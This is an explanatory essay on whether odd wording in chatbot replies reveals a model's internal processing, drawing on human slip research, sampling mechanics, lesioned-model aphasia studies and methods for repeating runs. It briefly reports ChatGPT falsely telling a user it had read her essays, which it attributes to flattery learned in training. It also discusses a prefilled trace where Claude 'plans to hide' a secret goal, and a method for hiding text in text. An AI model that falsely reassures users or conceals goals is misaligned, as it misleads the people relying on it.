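# Whether an AI system's apparent slips in wording reveal its internal processing

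## What a slip is and how a language model produces a word

A large language model is a program that continues text, and chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on one. Its output sometimes contains wording that looks like a human slip of the tongue. Many readers take such wording as evidence of the model's internal processing, believing that the chatbot accidentally revealed something or was still working out its answer mid-sentence. Whether they are right depends on what a slip is and how a model produces each word.

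An assistant answering a question about sleep might write "we humans need about eight hours a night". Another, asked to add two numbers, might write "36 + 59 is 85, wait, 95". Both examples are invented.

A real case from 2025 involves requests for a seahorse emoji. Some people are sure that their phones once had one, but none ever existed, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji*, which found that GPT-5 had great trouble with the request and that Claude did little better. Users posted replies in which ChatGPT introduced the emoji, printed a unicorn or a dragon, retracted it and then printed a shrimp. The blog post *llms and the seahorse emoji* (2025) quotes two guesses by Theia Vogel, who investigated the matter, about why models answer that the emoji exists. Many people in the training text may say that it does, or the models may generalise from the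 other sea creatures among the emoji. Someone formally proposed a seahorse emoji in 2018, without success.

### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Psychologists who study human error sort errors by what the person intended. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) defines a slip as an action that the person did not intend. In one example, a driver means to go to the fish store, which lies along nearly the same route as his home, but he misses the turn-off and drives home out of habit. Norman excluded errors in choosing a goal, making decisions and solving problems. By this definition, a driver who reaches the fish store as he intended but finds it closed has not made a slip.

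Reason (1995), in *Understanding adverse events*, similarly classes slips and lapses as failures of execution, and mistakes as failures of planning or problem solving. His medical examples come from *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*. A physician who writes 5 milligrams on a prescription instead of 0.5 has made a slip. A nurse who delivers a dose late has had a lapse, which is typically a failure of memory. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney trouble has made a mistake, because the action went as planned but the plan was wrong.

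Reason's scheme first requires that the person intended to act. Without a prior intention, he counts the event as an involuntary action rather than an error. This condition is easy to overlook when the "person" is a chatbot. Anyone who calls an output a slip is already claiming that the system was set to produce something else. Until someone has shown that it was, a chatbot's "we humans" is only an apparent slip, meaning a phrase that a reader finds odd.

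When people make a slip, we can usually find out what they meant to say. Norman, leading a discussion of papers on the representation of knowledge, once said "reputation", paused, and corrected himself to "representation". He knew which word he had intended. For his collection of slips, he wanted records made immediately after the event that were as complete as possible and included what the person had been thinking. Nobody has quite that kind of record for a chatbot's "85".

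In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) had drawn a different distinction, designed for machines. An "error of functioning" is a mechanical or electrical fault that makes the machine behave differently from how it was designed to. An "error of conclusion" is a false statement in the output, which is possible only when someone attaches meaning to the output signals. A machine with no faults could still type "0 = 1" repeatedly. By this distinction, "36 + 59 is 85" is almost certainly an error of conclusion, a false sentence produced by processors that did their multiplications correctly.

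Turing also described a machine that deliberately inserts arithmetic errors to pass for a human in his imitation game. The programmer wants those errors, so a wrong sum alone could be a slip, a mistake or the result of the program working as intended.

His first category is somewhat harder to apply to trained systems. "Otherwise than it was designed to do" has a clear meaning when programmers wrote every rule. A language model's engineers write the training procedure and the arithmetic, but the model's behaviour comes out of the training. A network can therefore run exactly as its code specifies and still do something its developer tried hard to train away.

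Whether a language model's output can even be false is disputed. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that what a sentence means on a given occasion depends on what the speaker intends. In "A bat is stuck in the window", for example, "bat" means an animal or a piece of sports equipment depending on which the speaker has in mind. They argue that language models cannot plausibly have the right kind of intentions, so their outputs lack literal meaning, however useful readers find them. "We humans" would be a good example for their argument, since whom "we" refers to depends on the speaker.

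Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, take the opposite view. They think that a sentence needs little to be meaningful, and that a chatbot's sentence can be true or false without any mind, intention or understanding behind it. For the wrong sum, their view seems more workable, since people do check such sentences against arithmetic and act on the result. But it accounts only for errors, not slips, because a sentence can be false without departing from anything the system was set to write.

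### From text to token

The software first splits the text into tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a symbol, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The model passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list at every position, using the lists at earlier positions and a large set of numbers called weights, which were set during training. The numbers the model computes along the way, called activations, depend on the text, while the weights stay the same from one conversation to the next.

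From the activations at the end of the stack the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. The scores become probabilities by this formula:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. $T$ is the temperature, which the operator sets. Dividing one token's probability by another's gives $p_i/p_j = \exp((z_i - z_j)/T)$, so at a given temperature the ratio depends only on the difference between the two scores. Lowering the temperature increases the higher-scoring token's advantage.

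In an example with only three possible tokens and made-up scores, the text so far is "36 + 59 is", and the model gives "95" a score of 3, "85" a score of 1 and "96" a score of 0.

| Temperature | "95" | "85" | "96" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.0% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 62.9% | 23.1% | 14.0% |

A separate program, the sampler, then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. At temperature 1, this model would write "85" in about one run out of nine, even though it gives the right answer a clearly higher score. As the temperature approaches zero, the wrong answer becomes very unlikely, and at exactly zero the software usually takes the top-scoring token.

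Derek Shiller of the research organisation Rethink Priorities emphasises this division between network and sampler in his essay *LLMs are weirder than you think*. The network is the product of very expensive training. The sampler is a short script that people write by hand and can replace without changing the network. A common version, nucleus sampling, ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the top ones until their probabilities add up to a chosen threshold, and draws only from those. Another removes most of the high-probability tokens to make the text less predictable. The same network produces different text with different samplers, so an odd word may come from the sampler.

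Sampling makes the psychologists' definitions hard to apply. The University of New Mexico course page *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* reproduces Reason's 1990 definition of error, which excludes failures due to "the intervention of some chance agency". Whether the sampler is a chance agency depends on what "the system" means. If it means the network alone, the "85" came from outside the system and is not the network's error. If it means the network and sampler together, the system was set to produce "85" one time in nine, and this time it did. The word is wrong on either view, but calling it a slip requires some argument.

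Once the sampler has drawn a token, the software adds it to the text, and the model processes the lengthened text to score the next one. The model handles a word it has just produced in the same way as a word a user typed. If the sampler happens to draw the wrong answer "85", the model continues from "36 + 59 is 85" as it would from any other text with that beginning. Bad draws can therefore lead to more bad draws. The Rethink Priorities essay shows output from OpenAI's GPT-4o turning into gibberish at temperature 2, where each improbable token leaves the model less certain about what comes next. Because the ordinary procedure only adds text, a model can correct a wrong word only by producing more text, such as "wait, 95", whereas a speaker who notices the error in time can stop before saying it.

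### The assistant and its lines

A network that has only learned to continue text from the internet makes a poor chatbot, so developers train it further in a stage called post-training. In one widely used method, they collect people's preferences among possible replies, build a model of those preferences, and adjust the network towards replies that the model scores highly. Developers also lay out each conversation as a script, with markers that show where the user's lines and the assistant's lines begin, and the network supplies the assistant's lines. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, describes the model as producing the output of an Assistant character. That character, with its name, manners and typical opinions, is the assistant persona.

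A network can be distinct from the persona whose words it produces. The Rethink Priorities essay describes an experiment in which researchers added statements to a model's training text that a fictional model named Pangolin answers in German. When they later had the model continue a script at a line labelled "Pangolin", it wrote in German. Shiller thinks the model predicted what would follow the label, without identifying itself as Pangolin. He grants that this is hard to distinguish from the behaviour of a method actor who takes on the part completely. On either account, the "we" in "we humans" is part of a character's line. The line may be badly written for an ordinary reason, such as that humans wrote most training text, and it would take further evidence to show that it reveals something about the network that wrote it.

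Many recent models also write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. The network and sampler produce it token by token, as they do the answer. Some products display the trace, some display a summary and some hide it. "36 + 59 is 85, wait, 95" would be unremarkable in a trace but more surprising in a finished answer, because developers often reward a correct final result and tolerate a messy trace.

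### What "intended" could mean for a model

If a slip is a departure from what the system was set to produce, identifying one requires a checkable definition of what the system was set to produce. The simplest candidate is the token that the model rated likeliest. By this standard, "85" is a slip whenever "95" had the higher score but the sampler picked "85". Anyone with access to the scores can apply this test, but it counts far too many words as slips, because at ordinary temperatures the sampler constantly picks tokens other than the top-scoring one, such as "large" when "big" scored slightly higher. At temperature zero, the top-scoring token is always picked, so nothing counts as a slip, however bizarre the text.

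A high score for a word also may not mean that the model endorses the resulting claim. Shiller compares the model's job with predicting how often students will choose each answer in a multiple-choice exam. A good predictor gives tempting wrong answers scores that match how often students choose them, without endorsing those answers. Similarly, a model trained on mostly libertarian text and some socialist text would score "theft" above "just" as the next word after "taxation is", without needing to take a side.

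One could instead look for a concept that the activations represent before the word appears. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* uses "intentions", in quotation marks, for a representation of the output that the model has predicted. Suppose researchers found "95" represented in the middle layers during a run where "85" got the highest score and was output. That would count as a slip by the represented-concept standard but not by the likeliest-token standard. The seahorse case also seems to be a candidate, because the blog post *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes one explanation in which the model builds an internal pattern for "seahorse" plus "emoji" that no token matches. Calling such a pattern an intention is still a choice, because activations can represent many things at once, including some that are merely related to the topic, and finding a concept there does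 not establish that the model was going to output it.

A slip can be judged against the developer's aims, a standard from outside the network. If a company trained its assistant to present itself as an AI, "we humans" departs from the behaviour the company trained for, whatever the scores and activations were. People who complain about a defective product usually have something like this standard in mind. But training can reward something other than what the developer wants. Stone and Stojnić discuss an exchange from 2025 in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg sent ChatGPT links to her essays and asked whether it was really reading them. It replied, "I am actually reading them—every word", but it had not retrieved the text. Developers list honesty among their aims for such systems, yet the tendency to tell users what they would like to hear seems, as Stone and Stojnić say, to be a natural side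 effect of training on human preferences. The reply departed from the stated aim, but it may have been what the training favoured.

Whether the seahorse emoji error counts as a slip depends on the standard used to judge it. No such emoji exists, so no output could have satisfied the user's request. A reply that promises the emoji starts from a false premise, and in Norman's terms an error in the goal is a mistake, not a slip. The dragon emoji that follows may still differ from what the model's activations represented, so one reply could contain a mistake and then a slip.

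### Two ways to read an odd word

Slips can be read as evidence of processing, because how a process goes wrong depends on its mechanism. Norman relied on this when he used collections of human slips to outline a theory of action, and researchers now collect models' errors for similar purposes. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) compares the errors of people and language models. It finds that the models' errors fall into categories in human-like proportions, but that the effects of order are weaker and less consistent in models than in people.

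That work draws on large sets of errors, and a single screenshot is weaker evidence. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) warns against confusing observed failures with the categories researchers choose for them, or with the underlying failure modes, which nobody can measure directly. "We humans" is an observed output, "slip" is a category, and the mechanism remains to be found. Turing set up a small programme on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the next one. A language model's errors are probably more orderly than that, but his example shows that output need not reveal the process behind it.

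The rival reading is that "slip" is only the reader's description. The network scored its tokens and the sampler drew one, just as they did for every unremarkable word in the reply, and a person then judged this word a mistake. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's position gives this reading its strongest support, because if a model has no intentions, its words cannot depart from them. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025) adds a method that makes a model write a coherent passage in which every word also helps encode some unrelated text. A reader who took the passage for a considered opinion would be wrong about why the words are there, and the paper points out that chance is an arbitrary constraint on ordinary generation too.

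Press reports on the seahorse emoji readily described the chatbot in human terms. Futurism wrote of ChatGPT's "stammering", and heise online described the chatbot as very keen to find a definitive answer. Stone and Stojnić connect this habit with the ELIZA effect, the tendency to assume that a system that uses ordinary language has far more complicated processes than it does. The effect is named after a 1960s program that used simple pattern matching to imitate a psychotherapist.

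The sceptical reading goes too far if it means that slips never reveal anything about internal processing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument concerns the intentions that give words their meaning, and no such intention is needed for a gap between the top-scoring token and the drawn one, or between a represented concept and the written word. But anyone who defends the evidential reading has to show in each case that one of these gaps was there. The answer may well differ between "we humans", the sum and the seahorse, and even between two runs of the same prompt. For example, "85" could come from an unlucky draw in one run, which is evidence about the sampler, and have the highest score in the next, in which case the network's arithmetic needs explaining.

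## What slips reveal about people, and whether the inference carries over to models

People have drawn two kinds of conclusions from human slips. Some infer a motive from a single slip, such as a wish or a worry that the speaker was keeping back. Others use a large collection of slips to infer how speech production works in everyone. The two inferences need different evidence, and someone who treats a chatbot's "we humans" as an admission is making the first.

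### One slip and one motive

In *The Psychopathology of Everyday Life* (1901), Sigmund Freud read slips and memory lapses as signs of motives the speaker had suppressed. In one case, a young man he met on holiday tried to quote a line from Virgil's *Aeneid*, "Exoriare aliquis nostris ex ossibus ultor" (roughly, "may some avenger arise from my bones"), but left out "aliquis" ("someone") and could not recall it. Freud supplied the word and asked him to report whatever it brought to mind. The man split it into "a" and "liquis", then thought of relics, liquid, several saints, and the blood of St Januarius, which worshippers in Naples expect to liquefy on certain days. Finally he admitted he was afraid a woman would tell him she had missed her period. Freud concluded that this fear had made him forget a word from a line that calls for descendants.

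The Italian philologist Sebastiano Timpanaro replied in *The Freudian Slip* (1974), drawing on his knowledge of manuscripts. Scribes who hold a phrase in memory while copying it tend to drop words the sentence doesn't need and to replace unusual wording with familiar wording. Philologists call the second habit banalization. "Aliquis" was easy to lose because the line makes sense without it and its grammar is odd. The verb addresses "someone" as "you", which is awkward in German. The young man also changed "nostris ex ossibus" to the more ordinary word order "ex nostris ossibus", an error of the same kind.

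Timpanaro's second objection seems to me more damaging to Freud's method. He took other words from the line and showed that each could have led the young man to think of the pregnancy just as well. "Exoriare", for example, means "arise" and easily suggests birth. If every word in the line leads to the worry, the fact that "aliquis" led there is no evidence that the worry made him forget it. The young man may well have been worried, but Freud's procedure would have uncovered the worry whichever word he forgot.

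Banalization also suggests a dull explanation of the chatbot's "we humans", which is the familiar wording in text written by people.

### Sounds and words that change places

Linguists who collected slips mostly ignored what the speaker might have wanted to hide. Victoria Fromkin's 1971 paper *The Non-Anomalous Nature of Anomalous Utterances* includes a speaker who meant "keep a tape" and said "teep a cape". The "t" of "tape" comes out two words early, so the speaker must have had "tape" available before starting to say "keep". Only single consonants moved, which suggests that speakers assemble words from units smaller than a syllable. Each consonant also took the other's place at the start of a word, as if the speaker's plan for the phrase had marked places for them.

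In another of Fromkin's examples, a speaker who meant to say "a current argument" said "an arrent curgument". The article changed from "a" to "an" to suit "arrent", which the speaker had not planned to say. The speaker must therefore settle the form of the article after the stage at which sounds are misplaced.

Speakers also swap whole words. Portillo López (2025), in *IMPERFECT LANGUAGE, ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE, AND THE HUMAN MIND*, gives the Spanish example "Saca el parque al perro" ("take the park to the dog") in place of "Saca al perro al parque" ("take the dog to the park"), citing the psycholinguist Merrill Garrett. Both swapped words are nouns, and their sounds are intact. The speaker seems to have chosen the words but assigned them to the wrong roles in the sentence before assembling any sounds.

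Garrett based his argument on how the two patterns differ over many errors. Words that change places usually belong to the same part of speech and often come from different phrases. Sounds that change places usually come from words close together, and the part of speech matters little ("keep" is a verb and "tape" a noun). If a single process did everything at once, there would be no obvious reason for the errors to follow two sets of rules. Garrett inferred that speakers first assign words to grammatical roles and later put forms and sounds in order. He also noted errors such as "trunked two packs" for "packed two trunks", where the stems move but the endings "-ed" and "-s" stay in place. The endings therefore seem to belong to a frame into which speakers insert the stems.

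In 1986, Gary Dell turned this kind of theory into a computer model, a network with units for words, parts of words and sounds. Activation spreads between connected units in both directions, and the most active unit of the right type fills the next place in the plan. A slip happens when a competitor, such as a word due later in the sentence, is briefly more active than the right unit. Because activation also flows back from sounds to words, the theory predicts that sound errors will produce real words more often than chance would, and that this tendency will weaken when speakers are rushed, because the feedback has less time to work. Researchers can test these predictions without knowing what any speaker was worried about.

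### Slips in the laboratory

People who collect overheard slips miss many errors and remember the amusing ones. In 1975 Bernard Baars, Michael Motley and Donald MacKay published a way of provoking slips. Participants silently read word pairs shown briefly one after another, such as "ball doze", "bash door" and "bean deck", in which the first word began with "b" and the second with "d". They then saw a pair with the consonants reversed, such as "darn bore", and a signal to say it aloud. Some said "barn door" instead. Such exchanges were much more common when they produced real words than when they produced nonsense, such as "bart doard" from "dart board". When the experimenters used only nonsense pairs, this difference disappeared. They took these results as a sign that speakers check planned speech before saying it, and that the check depends on what the task leads them to expect.

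Motley and Baars used the same method in 1979 to test an idea close to Freud's. They attached fake electrodes to one group of men and told them they might receive a shock. A provocatively dressed woman ran the session for a second group, and a control group had neither. The list contained nonsense pairs such as "shad bock", which turns into "bad shock", and "goxi furl", which turns into "foxy girl". The men who expected a shock made more of the electrical slips, and the men whose session the woman ran made more of the sexual ones.

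So a speaker's preoccupations can affect which slips occur, and Freud was not entirely wrong. But the experimenters knew what each group was preoccupied with, because they had arranged it, and the effect was a difference between groups. Inferring a preoccupation from one slip is much harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one man in ten has a certain worry, and that the worry raises his chance of a particular slip from 5% to 8%. If a man makes the slip, the probability that he has the worry is

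$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.08}{0.1 \times 0.08 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 0.15$$

The slip has moved the estimate from 10% to 15%. It is evidence, but nobody should confront him with it.

Motley, Carl Camden and Baars (1982) later found a better way to detect content that speakers hold back. They used word pairs that would produce a taboo word if participants swapped their sounds, and measured how much the participants sweated. Participants sweated more even when they read the pair correctly, as though they had formed the taboo phrase and stopped it. This evidence of suppressed content came from a measurement taken alongside the words, and the counterpart for a language model would be a reading of its activations.

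### A damaged model names pictures

Nobody has a collection of chatbot slips comparable to Fromkin's or Garrett's. In the closest research, researchers deliberately damage models and compare their errors with those of people with aphasia, a loss of language ability that follows brain damage, often a stroke. The most relevant study is *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026).

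Dell and others applied a two-stage account to patients naming pictures. In this account, a speaker finds a word and then assembles its sounds. Trouble at the first stage should produce errors such as "dog" for a picture of a cat, and trouble at the second should produce errors such as "mat". Yang and colleagues point out that the computer models that supported this account had the two stages built in and had vocabularies of only 30 to 40 words. The models' success was therefore weak evidence that people have two stages.

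LLaVA 1.6 is an openly available model that accepts images and text, and it was not built to imitate human speech. It produces text from a set of about 32,000 tokens, whose boundaries reflect how often letter sequences occur in text, and it has no step for assembling sounds. If people do have a separate stage for assembling sounds, damage to LLaVA should reproduce the patients' errors of meaning on the same pictures, but not their errors of sound.

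The researchers damaged one of the model's 40 layers at a time. They picked a share of the layer's units, from 10% to 100%, and changed every weight $w$ attached to those units:

$$w' = w(1+\varepsilon), \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is random noise with mean zero, and $\sigma$, which sets its typical size, took ten values from 1.1 to 2.0. Combining 40 layers, ten shares, ten noise levels, 185 pictures (ten for warm-up) and 50 random repetitions gave 37 million naming attempts. The human data came from 88 people with long-standing aphasia after a stroke, who named the 175 pictures of the Philadelphia Naming Test over 1,007 sessions.

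For each type of response, the researchers counted how often the patients and the damaged model gave it for each of the 175 pictures. They then ranked the pictures by frequency for the patients and for the model, and correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 would mean no relation. Most of the examples below come from an earlier paper by the same group, *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2026).

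| Response | Example for a picture of a butterfly | Prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | butterfly | match | 0.498 |
| Semantic: related in meaning | moth | match | 0.322 |
| Mixed: related in meaning and sound | dragonfly | match | 0.407 |
| Unrelated real word | table | match | 0.435 |
| Nonword that resembles the target | flitterfly | open | 0.347 |
| No response | (a blank or a refusal) | open | 0.419 |
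| Formal: a real word related only in sound | buttercup | no match | 0.110 |
| Neologism: an invented form unlike the target | "sassd" (for a tractor) | no match | 0.084 |

The first six correlations were statistically significant and the last two were not. Semantic errors matched even though they made up only 2.7% of responses, while formal errors made up 6.3% and did not match, so rarity does not explain the difference. Formal errors and neologisms did not match well at any depth of the network. The match for correct responses peaked when the damage was at layer 22, a little past the middle.

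This is a better test than most in the field because it could have failed. If the model had made sound-alike errors on the same pictures as the patients, the argument for a separate sound stage would have collapsed. But "six of eight" somewhat overstates the prediction's success. One of the six is the correct answer, which is not an error, and the researchers had left their predictions for two others open. Their explanation of the nonword result, that a word's difficulty at the first stage determines whether a nonword appears, is plausible but came after the fact. They also knew from their earlier study that LLaVA produces too few formal errors, although they had not compared individual pictures in that study.

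The difference between matching and non-matching error types is also less clear than the labels imply. The 95% confidence intervals for semantic errors (0.17 to 0.46) and formal errors (−0.04 to 0.26) overlap. Repeating the run with 50 random seeds does little to resolve this, because every repetition uses the same pictures and is compared with the same patients. Even in the strongest correlation, the two rankings share only about a quarter of their variation.

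Some of the agreement may simply reflect that certain pictures, such as those of stethoscopes and microscopes, were hard for both the patients and the model. Their most common errors matched on 117 pictures, and in every case that error was a failure to respond. On 36 others, the patients' most common error was a nonword, while the model's was always no response. A few failures had nothing to do with language. LLaVA almost never named the slippers correctly, for example, because the picture is ambiguous to it.

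Four smaller models showed weaker correlations for correct answers, between 0.21 and 0.27. The researchers say they cannot tell from those runs whether the split between meaning and sound errors holds in other models.

### Matches that depend on the search

In the group's earlier, larger study, Yang and colleagues searched 4,000 kinds of damage to the model, each repeated 50 times, for the one whose mix of responses came closest to that of each of 278 patients. For 97.8% of the patients, they found a setting that matched in at least six of seven categories. With so many settings, some are bound to match by chance. In a fairer comparison, they drew five settings at random, and at least one matched in six categories for 34.9% of patients. For five artificial profiles, with each category's count drawn independently, the figure was 25.8%. The model's errors do occur together somewhat as patients'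 errors do, but most of the 97.8% seems to be due to the search.

Matching the proportions of patients' error types is also a weaker result than matching the pictures on which the errors occur. A model could make as many semantic errors as a patient but make all of them on different pictures. The damaged model could produce neologisms in proportions like the patients', but the later study found almost no relation between the pictures on which the model produced them and those on which the patients did.

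The two papers give different explanations for why sound-alike words are scarce. In the earlier one, formal errors averaged at most 3.5% of the model's responses across layers, compared with about 38% for the patients in whom such errors dominate. Because the model readily produced nonwords that sounded like the target, the researchers thought it had some phonemic structure but could not retrieve real words by their sound. The later paper says the model does not encode sound at all. I think the first explanation fits the nonwords better, though the model could have produced many of them from spelling alone.

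Researchers studying written text have had a similar argument about how closely models' errors resemble human ones. *Bridging Brains and Models*, a 2025 paper on simulating aphasia, claims that damage to selected "experts", the specialised parts of a model that handle only some tokens, reliably mimics clinical patterns. The text became incoherent once the damage passed a threshold of 10% to 20% of the experts. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) reports that a classifier recognised the intended type of aphasia in 80% to 95% of outputs. However, the researchers had first fitted the models to text from real patients, which would be expected to produce some resemblance.

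Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, set weights to zero in five small models without selecting for a particular result. They scored 112,426 outputs for symptoms and compared them with 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a database of speech from people with and without aphasia. Repetition loops appeared in 43.4% of the model outputs and 10.9% of the human texts, while trouble finding words appeared in 0.3% of the model outputs and 22.2% of the human texts. In a subset labelled by speech-language experts, 50 of 306 human samples fitted a classical aphasia syndrome, but none of the 255 model samples did. The exact figures deserve some caution because another language model did most of the scoring and the tested models always produced their top-scoring token, which encourages loops. It is harder to explain the lack of classical syndromes by these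 limitations.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reached a more favourable answer by searching for damage that makes a model sound aphasic. The search switches off attention heads, the parts of a model that fetch information from earlier text, while the model tells the story of Cinderella or explains how to make a sandwich. It switches off more heads until a classifier gives the target type of aphasia a probability above one half, then restores any that didn't need to be off. It succeeded in 38 of 42 settings, compared with two for an earlier method, and human experts agreed with 90% of the classifier's labels. This is compatible with the findings of Roll and colleagues, because some damage can make a model sound aphasic even if damage chosen without that aim usually makes it sound like a broken model.

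Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, also linked the errors to places in the brain. They trained a statistical model to predict from a patient's errors where the stroke had damaged the brain, then gave it LLaVA's errors. In 67% of picture-naming conditions, the predicted damage was more like the real damage of the five patients whose errors were most similar to LLaVA's than like that of randomly chosen patients. But the researchers used LLaVA's errors both to predict the damage and to choose the five patients, so any error profile within the human range would probably do fairly well on this test, wherever it came from. They also warn that similar errors can hide different mechanisms. For instance, a failure to respond may come from trouble retrieving a word in a patient but from a general collapse of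 the output in a model.

### From damaged models to ordinary replies

A model's errors can be informative about it even when they don't look human. Roll and colleagues found that damage to attention and damage to the feed-forward parts, which process each position in the text separately, left different mixtures of symptoms. Feed-forward damage shifted the text towards vague content, stock phrases and loss of the topic, while attention damage shifted it towards problems of fluency and sound-like form. The difference was small, but it recurred across three families of models. Damage to early layers caused most of the trouble with grammar and meaning. Garrett's kind of inference therefore carries over to some extent, as a way to learn about the model's own organisation, though here it relied on 2,528 separate lesions whose locations the researchers knew.

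An ordinary chatbot reply offers neither advantage, and it comes from a model with intact weights, whereas the damage in these experiments is severe. In the LLaVA studies, a weight changes sign whenever $\varepsilon$ falls below −1. This happens to about 18% of the affected weights at the lowest noise level and 31% at the highest. Several of the studies also switched off random sampling, so their errors cannot include the odd words that it sometimes produces in everyday use. A stroke patient's errors are similarly an imperfect guide to a healthy speaker's slips, although Dell and others have used one theory for both.

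Comparisons between undamaged models and healthy people are rarer. Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, asked 160 people and six models for the plurals of invented words in four languages. The models were about as accurate as the people and did better in English and Spanish than in Catalan and Greek, which the researchers attribute to the amount of text available in each language rather than the complexity of its grammar. Similar accuracy does not show that models and people make the same kinds of error. The models are also old, and the task is narrow.

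A single error can mislead badly. Yang and colleagues found that the damaged LLaVA makes one type of error far too rarely, which is answering with a word related to the target only by sound. Yet when shown a pear, it answered "Pair". Anyone with only that answer would conclude that the model had confused two words that sound alike, but "pear" and "pair" also share three of their four letters.

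## Checking the record, repeating the run and ruling out ordinary causes

Someone with one odd reply and no access to the model's activations can still rule out many explanations for it. The first step is to establish exactly what the chatbot wrote and what text it was continuing.

### What to save

A useful record contains the exact wording of the whole conversation, the product and model version, the date and the sampling settings. It also includes any other text the model was given, such as the developer's hidden instructions (the system prompt), documents the product retrieved and notes it kept from earlier chats. An ordinary user can't see all of this, so it helps to note what is missing.

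The reader's inferences belong in a separate note, because people easily merge them with what they observed when they retell the story later. For example, "the reply contains the words 'our ancestors'" is an observation, while "the chatbot thinks it is human" is a theory about it.

It also matters who wrote each part of the reply. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a reasoning trace in which Claude Opus 4 plans to hide its secret goal of making paperclips. The researchers had written the opening of the trace, up to the words "my secret goal of". This inserted text, called a prefill, would not be apparent from a screenshot of the passage, which would look like a confession. The model only had to complete the sentence, and making paperclips is a stock goal in stories of AI takeover. Marks and colleagues, writing on Anthropic's blog, find it extremely implausible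 that Claude's training encouraged this goal. Readers don't have to rely on the company's judgment, because the claim that a secret goal existed came from the prefill.

Earlier turns can also help explain an apparent slip. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, had a language model play the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each of four models from 2024. For most of the human-like behaviours they counted, more than half of the first appearances came after the opening exchange. Once a reply contained one such behaviour, the next replies were more likely to contain others. Someone who saves only the last screen may therefore lose the turn that set the tone, or a request for role-play that explains the wording.

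### Whether chance is enough

In the earlier example of 36 + 59, the wrong answer "85" had a probability of about 11% at temperature 1 and 2% at temperature 0.5. At temperature 1, a sampler that keeps only the most likely answers until their combined probability reaches 90% would keep "95" and "85" and never draw "96".

A word with an 11% chance needs no special explanation when it turns up. In a long reply, much rarer words don't need one either. If each of 200 tokens has a 1% chance of an odd draw, the chance of at least one odd draw in the reply is

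$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

This calculation treats every token as equally likely to produce an odd draw and every draw as independent. In real text, most tokens are nearly certain and a few have many plausible options, so the figure is only a guide. Most odd draws would also be harmless, such as a slightly unusual adjective.

The chance that random sampling produces an odd word depends heavily on temperature, because halving the temperature squares the odds between any two tokens. Suppose an odd token has a 1% chance at each step and a single ordinary token has the other 99%. Halving the temperature raises the odds in favor of the ordinary token from 99 to 1 to 9,801 to 1, and the chance of an odd draw somewhere in 200 tokens falls from 87% to about 2%. Sampling is therefore a much less plausible explanation for an odd word if the product was running at a low temperature, but many chat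 products don't disclose their temperature.

Screenshots are also a biased sample, because people share the replies that surprised them. Suppose a product sends 100 million replies a day and one in a million contains a startling phrase by chance. Users could then post 100 startling screenshots every day. The rarity of the phrase doesn't rule out chance when nobody has counted the replies without it.

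### Repeating the run and changing the prompt

To see how often a slip recurs, a researcher can send the same prompt many times and count the odd replies. Each run needs a fresh conversation, because a model is more likely to write "we humans" if the phrase is already in the conversation. The researcher should decide beforehand what counts as odd, and exclude the original reply from the count because it prompted the test.

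The blog post *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground* uses the height of Mount Bartle Frere in Queensland as an example. Some websites give 1,622 metres, and others give 1,611, the figure from a 2016 survey. Asked for the height, GPT-4o produced "1" and ",", then gave "611" a probability of 99.3% and "622" a probability of 0.7%. In 500 runs at temperature 1, it answered 1,611 in 494 and 1,622 in six. The probabilities predict three or four wrong answers, and chance alone would produce six or more about one time in seven. The count is therefore consistent with the probabilities, and someone who can't see them can estimate them by repeating the run and counting the answers.

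Fifty runs are enough for a rough estimate. If one reply in 50 contains the odd wording, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 0.05% to 11%. This suggests the original wording was a rare draw, although it could also have depended on something in the original conversation that the repeats left out. If 40 replies contain it, the interval is about 66% to 90%. An unlucky draw can't explain a rate that high, because the network must be assigning most of the probability to this wording or to words that lead to it.

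No odd replies in 50 is weaker evidence than it looks. If the true rate is $p$, the chance that all 50 runs come out clean is $(1-p)^{50}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058$$

A behaviour that occurs in nearly 6% of replies has about a one in twenty chance of not appearing in 50 runs. Fifty runs without the behaviour therefore don't rule it out, and a user's report that they "tried it again and it was fine" is even weaker evidence.

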